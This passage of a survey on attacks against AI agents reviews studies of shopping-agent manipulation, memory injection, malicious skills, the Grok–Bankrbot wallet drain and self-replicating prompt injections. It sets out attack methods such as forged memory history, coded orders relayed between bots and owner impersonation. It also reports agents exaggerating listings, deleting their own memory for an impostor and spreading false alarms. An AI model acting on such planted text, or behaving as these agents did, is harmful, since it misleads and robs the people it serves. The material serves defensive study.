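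Moltbook promoted a limit of one agent per person, but its owners had an average of 88 agents each, and Zenity Labs easily ran several accounts at once. A stricter registry could help a platform find and ban the person behind an attack, but an agent still couldn't use it to determine whether a post by a verified account was safe to act on.

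## Marketplaces where agents read listings, reviews and offers

Sellers write listings to win customers, and buyers expect some flattery, so an agent that shops for its owner can't treat every attempt to influence it as an attack.

A listing can contain false claims, instructions for the buyer's agent, or both. The sword named "Cheapest Sword in Town" has a false name but contains no instructions. Customers write the reviews on the same page, and the platform decides which products come first and which ones get a badge.

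### Position, badges and honest rewording

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues (2025) measured how much each part of a product page affects an agent's choice. They built a mock online shop called ACES and had agents choose products from it thousands of times. Each time, they randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags. This let them separate the effect of a tag from the quality of the product that carried it.

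They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score U and makes the chance of choosing it proportional to e^U. The score is the sum of the effects of position, tags, rating, and the logarithms of the price and the number of reviews, plus a constant for each product. The table shows how the chance of being chosen changed for a product that an agent would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

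| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" tag from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The model's coefficients can also be used to express each effect as a price change. For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.060 to the score, while the logarithm of the price had a coefficient of −1.623. A seller who gained the tag could therefore multiply the price by e^(1.060/1.623), an increase of about 92%, and still sell as much as without it. The same calculation gives increases of 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

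Position mattered about as much. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and five times as often when it was in the second or third column of the top row. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The bias persisted when the agents received a plain JSON list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce it.

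Sellers don't control the order of the listings or the badge, so the researchers also tested the description. They picked one of eight products and had a second model rewrite its description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised a mousepad's share by 21.8 points and another raised a phone cover's by 23.6.

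The models in these tests date from 2025. Besbes and colleagues later ran ACES with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3.0 Pro. The effects were in the same direction as before, and position again affected each model differently. Newer agents were better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but updating a model could sharply change which products it bought.

Other work suggests that position now matters less for many models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) audited hotel recommendations and found that models recommended the first hotel in the list only 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points more often than the others, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, where the gap was about 26 points. Wadi and Ma's *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026) compared five models over 7,000 shopping sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the models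 put less effort into reasoning. A shopping service that limits reasoning to save money may therefore bring the bias back.

Writing a clearer description is legitimate, even if it wins a fifth of the market. A seller can also claim, at no cost, that the product is a best-seller, and an agent that reads only the listing cannot check whether this is true. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of such claims as ACES measures that of badges, by the price difference that would have the same effect on an agent's choice.

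### Sellers' agents that exaggerate on their own

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when agents write listings as well as read them. The listings were for real programs, taken from an online store, that fetch data from Amazon or Instagram. An agent that needs a product's price or an account's follower count can call one of these programs as a tool, and it chooses which one by reading the sellers' descriptions.

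For each platform, the researchers used ten tools and 360 questions, covering 12 kinds of information about each of 30 products or accounts. They ran every tool on every product or account before the market opened, so they knew which questions each tool could answer. On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions, while four tools answered none.

Each tool then got its own seller agent. In every round, the seller saw the original description, a sample of the tool's real output, the competitors' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. The seller's only objective was to get its tool chosen more often in the next round, and the prompt didn't mention honesty or exaggeration. The buyers were Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They saw only the descriptions, which were limited to 300 characters.

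Tang and colleagues checked each description's claims about the kinds of information the tool would return. A claim counted against the seller's honesty if that kind of information wasn't in the sample the seller saw, and against the description's accuracy if the tool didn't return it for at least half of the products or accounts. A seller can fail the honesty test with a true claim, since one sample doesn't show everything that a tool can return.

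Sellers running on all five models tested promised more and more, including information that their tools usually failed to deliver. By the end, descriptions by sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 unsupported claims on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, while no other model averaged more than 0.8. The sellers that exaggerated less still didn't remove false claims from the vendors' original descriptions.

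With four of the seller models, buyers did about as well as before because they still chose tools that could answer their questions. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied each other until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and the buyers resorted to choosing by list order. The share of questions answered dropped from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, close to the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram it dropped from 77% to 40%, compared with 35% for random choice.

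A search for planted instructions would have found none in these descriptions, and even a more capable buyer would have had little information to judge them by. Real buyers usually know more. Tang and colleagues hid the vendors' names, the prices and the number of past uses, and every question started a new session, so no buyer could learn from a bad purchase. Their result shows how exaggeration can affect a market without reputation. Reviews and records of past performance might limit the harm, if sellers can't fake those too.

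### False credentials and planted instructions in Magentic Marketplace

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then negotiated with each other in Slack on the volunteers' behalf, and the volunteers exchanged real goods as their agents had agreed. Deliberate deception is easier to study in a simulation, where nobody loses money.

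*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a marketplace simulation built at Microsoft. Each customer had an agent that looked for a restaurant meal or a building contractor, and each business had an agent that answered questions and made offers. A customer's agent could search, send messages, receive offers and pay. The larger of the two markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

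The researchers scored each purchase as U = V × F − P. V is the value to the customer of a suitable purchase, set at twice the average price of the items they wanted. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. P is the price. A customer whose agent buys the wrong meal therefore loses the full price. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score.

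To test for manipulation, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. Three changes were familiar from human advertising: invented awards and certificates, made-up reviews and customer numbers, and scare stories about competitors' hygiene. The other two were prompt injections, one disguised as a system instruction to choose the business and the other as an emergency warning against its rivals.

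Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all the manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the emergency warning had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often diverted all of these models' payments to the dishonest business, and the two open models also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or invented popularity.

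The scare stories and the emergency warning both make false claims about competitors to keep the buyer away from them, so the worst advertising differs little from an attack. A filter that looks for text that imitates a system message might catch the warning but miss the scare stories, even though believing either would lead the buyer to make the same mistake.

An agent that resists manipulation can still choose poorly among offers. In a separate test, every model strongly preferred the first offer it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time and almost never choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors.

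A business can exploit this habit by replying quickly, without writing anything misleading. The researchers suspect that the habit also partly explains why customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to consider. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain in the larger restaurant market fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

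All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably overstate how often planted instructions would work on the best agents of late 2026. The preference for first offers may also have faded if it depends on reasoning effort, as Wadi and Ma found for list position. A platform might also be able to fix this preference easily without changing the model, by holding all offers until a deadline and presenting them together.

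### Reviews written for someone else's agent

A seller can also be the victim. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark that sorts attacks on web agents by victim, includes a test in which a user asks an agent to review a product based on recent customer reviews. One of those reviews is a fake safety alert claiming that the product is contaminated and that bots wrote the favourable reviews. It also contains a request for any automated assistant reading the page to repeat the warning. The attack succeeds if the agent posts a negative review that includes the false claims.

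The agent's owner loses at most some credibility, while the seller gets a second hostile review that appears to come from an independent customer. Later agents may read both reviews. The planted text also appeals to the agent's concern for other people, so an agent trained to take safety warnings seriously could be more likely to pass it on.

Reviews can cause harm in other ways, as when Choi and colleagues' forged page element led an agent to press the buy button. An agent can't simply ignore reviews, because they are one of the few parts of a product page that the seller doesn't write. In ACES, ratings and review counts strongly influenced all three models.

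### When a provider enlists the buyer's own assistant

Proactive assistants make suggestions without being asked. One might notice from its owner's notes that a trip is coming up and propose a hotel. It knows the owner's budget, habits and past complaints, which hotels would find useful but normally can't see.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, studied whether a provider can profit from this knowledge without ever obtaining it. The provider could write only the text that accompanied its own product. It couldn't change the published facts about any product, and it knew nothing about the individual user. Its text contained general directions for the assistant, which were the same for every user. They asked the assistant to do up to three things:

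- keep the provider's product at the centre of the recommendation
- connect the product's real features to what the assistant knew about the user
- offer further help with the product, such as a checklist for setting it up

The researchers wrote tasks about shopping, travel, software and work, each with three products to choose from. The provider's product always met the user's basic requirements, but in a third of the cases it was worse and more expensive than the alternatives. They ran the tasks in three existing test environments for proactive assistants (PARE, TGL and ProPerSim). GPT-5 was the assistant, and six models each played the user, who made the final decision. The researchers ran 144 trials for each combination of environment, user model and planted text.

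With neutral product text, the simulated users approved the provider's product in 9.5% of trials in PARE, 15.9% in TGL and 27.0% in ProPerSim, averaged over the six user models. With the full set of directions, they approved it in 86.9%, 62.8% and 60.6%. The rate rose in all 18 combinations of environment and user model. When GPT-5 also played the user, the researchers tested the directions separately:

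| Directions in the product text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Promote the product | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Promote it and connect it to the user | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Promote it and offer further help | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Beyond promoting the product, connecting it to the user increased acceptance the most. To check whether length alone explained this, Wang and colleagues showed saved recommendations from PARE to simulated users again. Users accepted 55.8% of the ordinary promotional recommendations and 60.5% of those expanded to about twice the length. They accepted 90.7% of the recommendations that correctly connected the product to the user, although these were shorter than the ordinary ones. They rejected every recommendation that described the wrong configuration for them, regardless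 of its length.

Part of the effect in PARE may come from better service. With neutral text, PARE's assistant almost never used what it knew about the user, so the planted directions also made it explain its recommendation more fully. ProPerSim's assistant used this information even with neutral text, and its gain was less than half as large, though still 33.7 percentage points. In all three environments, the assistant used its knowledge of the user to promote a product that the provider had chosen.

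In another 25 tasks, the provider wanted the user to agree to something in a conversation, such as joining an event or taking on unpaid work. The number of users who gave full approval rose from two (8%) to six (24%). These users were also simulated, so neither experiment shows how often real people would agree.

Human salespeople also tailor their pitch to what customers say about themselves, but customers know whom the salesperson works for and can be careful about what they reveal. The users in this study heard the pitch from their own assistant, which had access to their notes and no visible reason to prefer one product. Wang and colleagues argue that permission to publish text about a product doesn't give a provider the right to direct the user's agent. This is a more useful way to separate persuasion from attack than checking whether a claim is true, because it also covers directions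 that contain no false statements.

The line between facts and directions is hard to enforce, because a provider can phrase a direction as a fact. A person reads "Ideal for anyone with a bad back" as a description of a chair, but an assistant may also take it as a reason to search its owner's notes for back trouble. The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two don't cover this case either, because the assistant doesn't send private data out and only makes proposals.

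### Skills, where the text is meant to be followed

An agent is expected to "trust, follow, and reuse" a skill, as *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) puts it, so it can't treat the skill as mere information and ignore any orders in it, as it reasonably could with a description of a chair. The owner therefore has to decide whether to trust the author before the agent reads the text, usually based on a name, a description and a download count.

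*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that in early 2026, ClawHub, the main registry of skills for OpenClaw, required only a single instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill. It also reports that no registry verified its publishers' identities. Attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings, so that the malicious versions ranked above the originals.

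Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with his own OpenClaw agent. SC Media reported that they found 341 malicious skills, and that 335 of these seemed to belong to one campaign. Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February 2026 and named it ClawHavoc. Koi later raised its count to 824 as the registry grew.

Other researchers arrived at different numbers:

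- Antiy's *ClawHavoc* analysis, by a Chinese security company, extended Koi's work. By 5 February, Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.
- Bitdefender reported that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Koi's first count works out at 12%.
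- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) gives a much lower figure of 76, because it includes only skills that the researchers had confirmed by hand. They didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

The counts also depend on how researchers treat copies. Attackers often republished the same skill under a new name or account, and the study that confirmed 76 counted each copy separately. The large totals therefore reflect a few busy attackers more than many separate ones. They also don't show how many people installed the skills, and the download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them.

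*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills and found that 607 (86.3%) offered a harmless-looking task but required the user or agent to install something malicious first. In the ClawHavoc campaign, the programs that victims installed on Mac and Windows computers stole passwords, keys for AI services and servers, and data from cryptocurrency wallets.

Criminals have long hidden this kind of malware in ordinary software packages, and *MalSkillBench* regards most of the cases as the same abuse in a new setting. The few exceptions include two skills, one called moltbookagent, that rewrote the agent's description of its identity and purpose. Such an attack needs no malicious program because the agent carries it out itself. Unit 42 points out that an installed skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

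OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, according to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026). By the time SpaceMolt's skill was on ClawHub, the registry was also publishing automated reviews, such as the one that warned about other players' messages. Scanning works best against known malicious programs, and is less suited to skills whose own files contain only a request to install something from elsewhere, or plain-language instructions to misuse the owner's accounts. *ClawHub Security Signals* found that different scanners disagreed about the same skills, and argues that a review has to consider what a skill is meant to do, what access it uses and where it sends data, as well as its code.

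### Grok and Bankrbot

In May 2026, a post on the social network X led to a real financial loss. Bankrbot is a trading agent that people can instruct by mentioning it in a public post. It managed a cryptocurrency wallet assigned to Grok, the AI model that answers questions on X.

On 4 May, an X user sent Grok a coded message. Grok decoded it and publicly posted the result, a request addressed to Bankrbot to transfer funds. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's holder and sent the user 3 billion DRB, a cryptocurrency token. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the tokens' value at $150,000–200,000.

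CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the attacker never obtained the wallet's private key. The attacker had no authority over the wallet, and Grok had not decided to spend anything. Bankrbot correctly identified Grok's account as the one that posted the order, but it didn't take into account that the words came from someone else. Checking the sender more carefully would not have helped, since Grok had sent the message.

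The news aggregator ThreatCluster reports in *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* that the attacker returned about 80% of the money after being identified and contacted.

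## Text that stays in memory or passes from agent to agent

When Grok repeated a stranger's order in public, Bankrbot took the order for Grok's own. An agent can make a similar mistake when it saves a stranger's text and later reads it as part of its own memory. In both cases, the text continues to have effects after the task in which the agent first read it, and each later reader is less likely to find out who wrote it.

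### How a stranger's text becomes part of an agent's history

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's software saves notes or past conversations in a file or database and later adds some of them to the context. With this memory, the owner doesn't have to repeat an address or a preference in every session.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, divide an agent's context at time t into four parts:

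c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)

Here p is the prompt a user types, d is outside data such as web pages and social media posts, k is fixed knowledge, and h is the history of interactions. Direct prompt injection changes p, indirect prompt injection changes d, and memory injection changes h.

An attacker could break into the agent's database and edit the history directly, but it is easier to put text in a prompt or a web page that the agent will read. The software adds each exchange to the history, so text that arrives at one step can be in the history at the next. By then, the model may treat it as a record of what the agent itself has done or agreed to.

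### A Discord message that redirected a transfer on X

Patlan and colleagues tested this on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million at the time. The researchers connected a bot to X and gave it a wallet. When they replied to one of its posts and asked for 0.001 ether, the bot paid, first on a test network and then with real money.

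They stopped this simple attack by wrapping posts in tags that marked them as data and telling the model not to follow instructions inside the tags. But if the history contained a recent genuine transfer that the owner had made through another channel, the bot paid the attacker on X despite the tags, apparently because the request resembled one it had already carried out.

ElizaOS kept its conversations with all users, on all platforms, in one database. In the main demonstration, an outsider sent the bot a Discord message containing forged conversation history, written in the format the bot used for its own memory. The message ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered only the question but saved the whole message. Later, a different user asked the bot on X to transfer some ether, and the bot sent it to the outsider's address on a test network.

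The user on X made an ordinary request, so a filter that checked only the posts on X would have found nothing wrong. The forged history worked much like the data injections that Choi and colleagues studied, except that it looked like the agent's own past instead of a tool's output. A separate memory for each user would have prevented this transfer, but it would not protect a single-owner agent that saves text from a web page or an email.

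### What the defences achieved

To measure the problem, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of cryptocurrency tasks based on AgentDojo. It has 135 multi-step tasks with 564 attacks, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The tasks include transferring money, trading, and voting in online organisations.

On the longer tasks, the researchers compared attacks in outside data with attacks in memory under three sets of instructions. The default instructions did not specifically warn about such attacks, the second set warned the model about risky content in memory and tool results, and the third required it to ask the user before any transaction. All three marked retrieved text as data. The table combines results from the three groups of tasks for two of the four models.

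| Model and instructions | Success of attacks in outside data | Success of attacks in memory | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, default | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, warning | 29% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o, confirmation | 5% | 48% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, default | 2% | 75% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, warning | 1% | 51% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, confirmation | 1% | 40% | 75% |

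Requiring confirmation gave the lowest attack rates, but GPT-4o then completed only 19% of its ordinary tasks, probably because it kept stopping to ask a user who wasn't there. Even with a real user, as d’Oleire Uquillas points out in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, the agent may ask for permission and still fill in the attacker's address, which the user then has to notice.

The gap between the two kinds of attack probably overstates how much more dangerous memory is, because part of it may come from differences in rank and style. In a sample run printed in the paper, the planted memory reached the model in a message marked as the user's, which ranks above the tool results that carried the other attacks. The attacks in outside data also came in a conspicuous wrapper announcing an important message, which a model may recognise, while a neutral phrase introduced the false memories. But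 software in real agents often gives memory a high rank and a neutral presentation too.

Fine-tuning worked better than warnings in the instructions, which stopped only about 30% of the attacks. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with memory injections added and 3,000 harmless requests. On the single-step tasks, the attack success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the share of attacked tasks that the model completed correctly rose from 44.6% to 85.1%. The researchers didn't test the fine-tuned model on the longer tasks. The attacks used in training were also of the same general kind as those in the test, so a different kind of attack might succeed more often.

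The weakness also appeared outside cryptocurrency. In a small test of nine tasks with Browser-Use, an agent that browses the web, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time without defences. Warnings and markers around retrieved text stopped most attacks in web pages, but one false entry in the history could still lead the agent to leak its user's name, date of birth and address.

All these models are from 2025 or earlier. CrAIBench also put the false memory directly into the context, so its rates don't account for the chance that an agent never saves or never retrieves the text.

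### One message and many later questions

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measured retrieval. The attacker sends an agent a single message and can't read or edit its memory. One part of the message is full of common terms from a chosen topic, such as health, so that later questions about the topic are likely to retrieve the message. The other part is a short string of characters that a program has tuned to make the model give a fixed reply.

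The attack works only if the agent retrieves the message and the string then has its effect. On MemoryOS, a system that groups older conversations by topic, the average result was:

chance of success = chance of retrieval × chance of success once retrieved = 46.5% × 76.6% = 35.6%

On MemGPT, another memory system, the overall rate was 18.1%.

The planted message became less effective with time. Averaged across topics, the agent retrieved it for 61.4% of the first questions after the attack, but only 35.4% of the first 50. Between questions, the researchers added only conversations about other topics. An owner who often discusses health would add more health records to compete with the planted one, so the agent's retrieval of it might decline faster.

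This is good evidence that one message can affect many later answers, but weaker evidence of danger to a typical agent. The fixed reply was an insult, and the test didn't try to make the agent take an action. Plain written orders never worked, although the agent retrieved them almost as often as the tuned string. The attacker needs the model's internal values to tune the string, and those are public only for open models.

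A string tuned on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 75.6% of retrievals on a fine-tuned copy of that model, but never on the 3B or 14B versions. A string tuned on the 1.5B and 7B versions together succeeded in 64.2% of retrievals on the 14B version. A string tuned for Qwen and Mistral had no effect on Llama. An attacker therefore has to know roughly which model the agent uses, but can join strings for several models into one message.

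Tian and colleagues also tried screening records as the agent retrieved them. Three detectors of planted instructions reduced the attacks' overall success rate only from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. A filter for unusual text stopped every attack but also rejected 71.8% of harmless records.

InjecMEM depends on systems that store conversations word for word. A system that saves only summaries might remove the attack's tuned string, though a false statement in ordinary language could survive the summary.

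### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to Discord, and files for its memory and instructions that it could edit. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

OpenClaw advises against using its agents with several people, and especially against letting untrusted people reach them through channels such as Discord. The researchers did this anyway and let the agents run any command on their machines. They looked for examples of failure but didn't estimate how often it happens, so the cases show only what can go wrong in such a setup.

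#### A rulebook that an outsider could edit

One researcher persuaded an agent named Ash, which he did not own, to write a "constitution" with him for running a Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, and the researcher could still edit the document. Any check Ash made when it agreed to the rules therefore did not cover rules he added later.

He added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. When he reminded Ash to follow the document, it refused about half the time. He then reworded the rule, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash sent manipulative emails to another agent to try to make that agent shut down, and it removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Ash also shared the link with another agent, although nobody had told it to.

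The refusals gave little protection because the researcher faced no penalty for them and learned from them what to change. If Ash had saved a copy of the document instead of a link, the researcher could still have planted a bad rule at the start, but later edits would not have reached Ash.

#### A display name that worked in a new channel

Another researcher made Ash suspicious by repeatedly asking for private information, then changed their display name to Chris, the name of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's user ID hadn't changed and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation from there and accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its name and gave the researcher administrative access.

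Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel.

ElizaOS failed because it carried an attacker's text from one channel to another, while Ash failed because it did not carry over its suspicion. Changing how much memory channels share can't solve both problems. An agent would need to keep its own warnings available everywhere while limiting where a stranger's text can go.

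#### What the agents forgot

Agents can also have trouble removing text or keeping a useful lesson. After a researcher complained that Ash had named him in public, Ash deleted researchers' names from its memory files and told him the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current conversation. An owner who cleans an agent's memory after an attack would therefore also need to end any session that has already loaded the bad text.

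In another case, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to explore their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the session.

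#### A broadcast refused and a false alarm sent

One researcher tried to use an agent to spread instructions to other agents. He asked it to publish a fake system update containing encoded text that instructed any agent reading it to send its identifier to an outside email address and post a false warning about data loss. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

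After the two weeks, a different researcher posed as Ash's owner, told it that a named person was threatening him and others, and asked it to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed all its contacts and tried to post the claim on Moltbook, but its account was suspended for an unrelated reason.

Ash may have spread the false alarm because it had no hidden text to decode or because it seemed to come from Ash's owner. With only one example of each kind of message, the study can't show which mattered more. The people and agents who received the email got an urgent message from an agent they knew, with no planted instructions to detect.

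### Laboratory worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Text can spread in a similar way if it leads an agent to repeat it where other agents will read and repeat it.

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after an early internet worm. An email assistant saved an incoming message in its database, retrieved it while writing a reply, and copied it into the reply. The recipient's assistant could then save it too. Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* applied the idea to teams of agents that pass work to each other. An agent that read the planted text included it in the output it passed to the next agent. Both were laboratory experiments with models that are now obsolete.

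The members of such a team have good reason to rely on each other. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of four agents on 300 attacks, using ten models, and concluded that the teams were highly vulnerable. In half of the attack types, the researchers altered the instructions of one or more agents at the start, and those agents then gave wrong answers, contradicted each other or worked together to mislead the rest. These tests measure how much harm a compromised agent can do, but not how easily an outsider's text could compromise one.

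### What spread depends on

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the order of events that lets text persist and spread through files:

W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

The sign ≺ means "happens before". The agent writes text influenced by the attacker to a file f (W). Later, the software loads that file into the model's context (R), and the model then takes a high-risk action (A), such as changing its settings or messaging other agents. If a message leads another agent to write the text to one of its own files, the sequence starts again with that agent.

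Whether an attacker's text returns therefore depends largely on which files the software reloads automatically. The software often loads a list of tasks at scheduled check-ins, like those that bring agents back to Moltbook, so text planted in that list returns without further effort from the attacker. Zha and Wang analysed the source code of three open-source agent frameworks and found 31 places where an agent could store text that would later reach the model. The software loaded text from 26 of these places into the user's prompt and from the other five into the system prompt.

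The agents followed planted text more often when it returned in the user's prompt than in the system prompt, although the system prompt officially ranks higher. Zha and Wang suggest that models treat the user's prompt as a direct request and the system prompt as background. They describe the rates only as "high" and "lower" and leave detailed measurements to a later version of the paper.

Agents often summarise or rephrase the text they read, which can remove the instruction to copy it further. Zha and Wang used a set of models to write text that kept its effect after such changes. In their test systems, this text passed through three steps between agents on different frameworks, with no human action after the start. They informed the developers and withheld the frameworks' names and the attack texts.

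Finally, the text has to reach enough other agents. Suppose each affected agent's message reaches ten others, and 5% of them store and repeat it. Each affected agent then affects an average of 0.5 others, and the text dies out. If 20% repeat it, each affects two others on average, and the text spreads until it runs out of new agents. A private team of three has few agents to spread to, but a low success rate can be enough on a network where thousands of agents read the same popular posts.

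The sequence also suggests where to interrupt an attack. An agent might have to read untrusted text and save notes about it, but its software could keep those notes out of later contexts or withdraw risky tools after loading the notes. Zha and Wang propose a defence based on such rules. It requires tracking which text an outsider influenced.

### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that in June, while testing its own models, it had found injections that copy themselves. It used GPT-Red, an automated system that searches for attacks so that OpenAI can train models against them. The search rewarded attacks that made a model repeat the injection somewhere others could read it.

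CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's post, describes three examples:

- In the simplest, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email led the assistant to reply in Spanish and include the original email, so the reply carried the same instructions to its next reader.
- In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet based on a set of data. A fake system warning in the data led the agent to delete its report and copy the attack into a file.
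- In the third, an agent followed a chain of apparently related messages in Slack until it was working for the attacker, and then forwarded the injection.

The email and file attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and the Slack attack worked on the larger GPT-5.5. Models much newer than those in the 2024 experiments can therefore still pass on such text, at least when attackers use an automated search for weaknesses. The examples don't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. OpenAI expects future models to resist these injections better because their training will include them.

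### Evidence from outside laboratories

As of late 2026, there appears to be no well-documented case of planted text that kept copying itself between different owners' agents outside a test. OpenAI said it had seen no sign of its self-replicating injections outside its training environments. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the attacks affected only simulated tools. OpenAI's statement is evidence about its own systems, but it can't rule out spread among agents that run on other companies' models.

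Some of the steps needed for text to spread from agent to agent have happened in real products. On Moltbook, some agents wrote their own versions of Zenity Labs' posts, and Copilot in Word copied Måløy's hidden instructions into a new document. Neither case showed several agents passing the text along in a chain. OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a public wiki, where they left each other notes, according to 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on Reuters reporting. However, the agents wrote those notes themselves.

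The term "AI worm" has more than one meaning in the news. In June 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) used it for a prototype of AI malware, which is a program rather than text that agents repeat. In October, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) covered a report in which Anthropic identified AI worms as a new threat.

Even a real case could be hard to confirm, because investigators would need records from several owners showing that each agent read the text, stored or repeated it, and passed it to the next. A public network shows only the posts, and it is often unclear, as on Moltbook, who or what wrote them.

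## How often attacks succeed, and what training and filters change

Whether planted text spreads between agents or does any harm depends on how often agents act on it. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%. Some models resist better than others, but the tests also differ in what the attacker knows, where the text appears and what counts as success.

### What the tests count

In a typical test, a user gives an agent a harmless task, and an attacker with a different goal leaves text where the agent will read it during the task. The researchers then apply a rule to decide whether the attack worked.

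*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that browsed working copies of GitLab and a forum like Reddit. The attacker had only the powers of an ordinary account holder. They could open issues, write posts and add comments, but could not change a page's layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The user asked the agent for something easy, such as a comment on a post. The attacker had one of 21 goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the user's account.

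The researchers counted partial and complete successes separately. An attack partly succeeded if the agent abandoned the user's task for the attacker's. A language model judged this from the agent's reasoning and actions. An attack completely succeeded if the site ended up in the state the attacker wanted, which a program checked. The researchers also recorded how often the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that did nothing would otherwise look perfectly secure.

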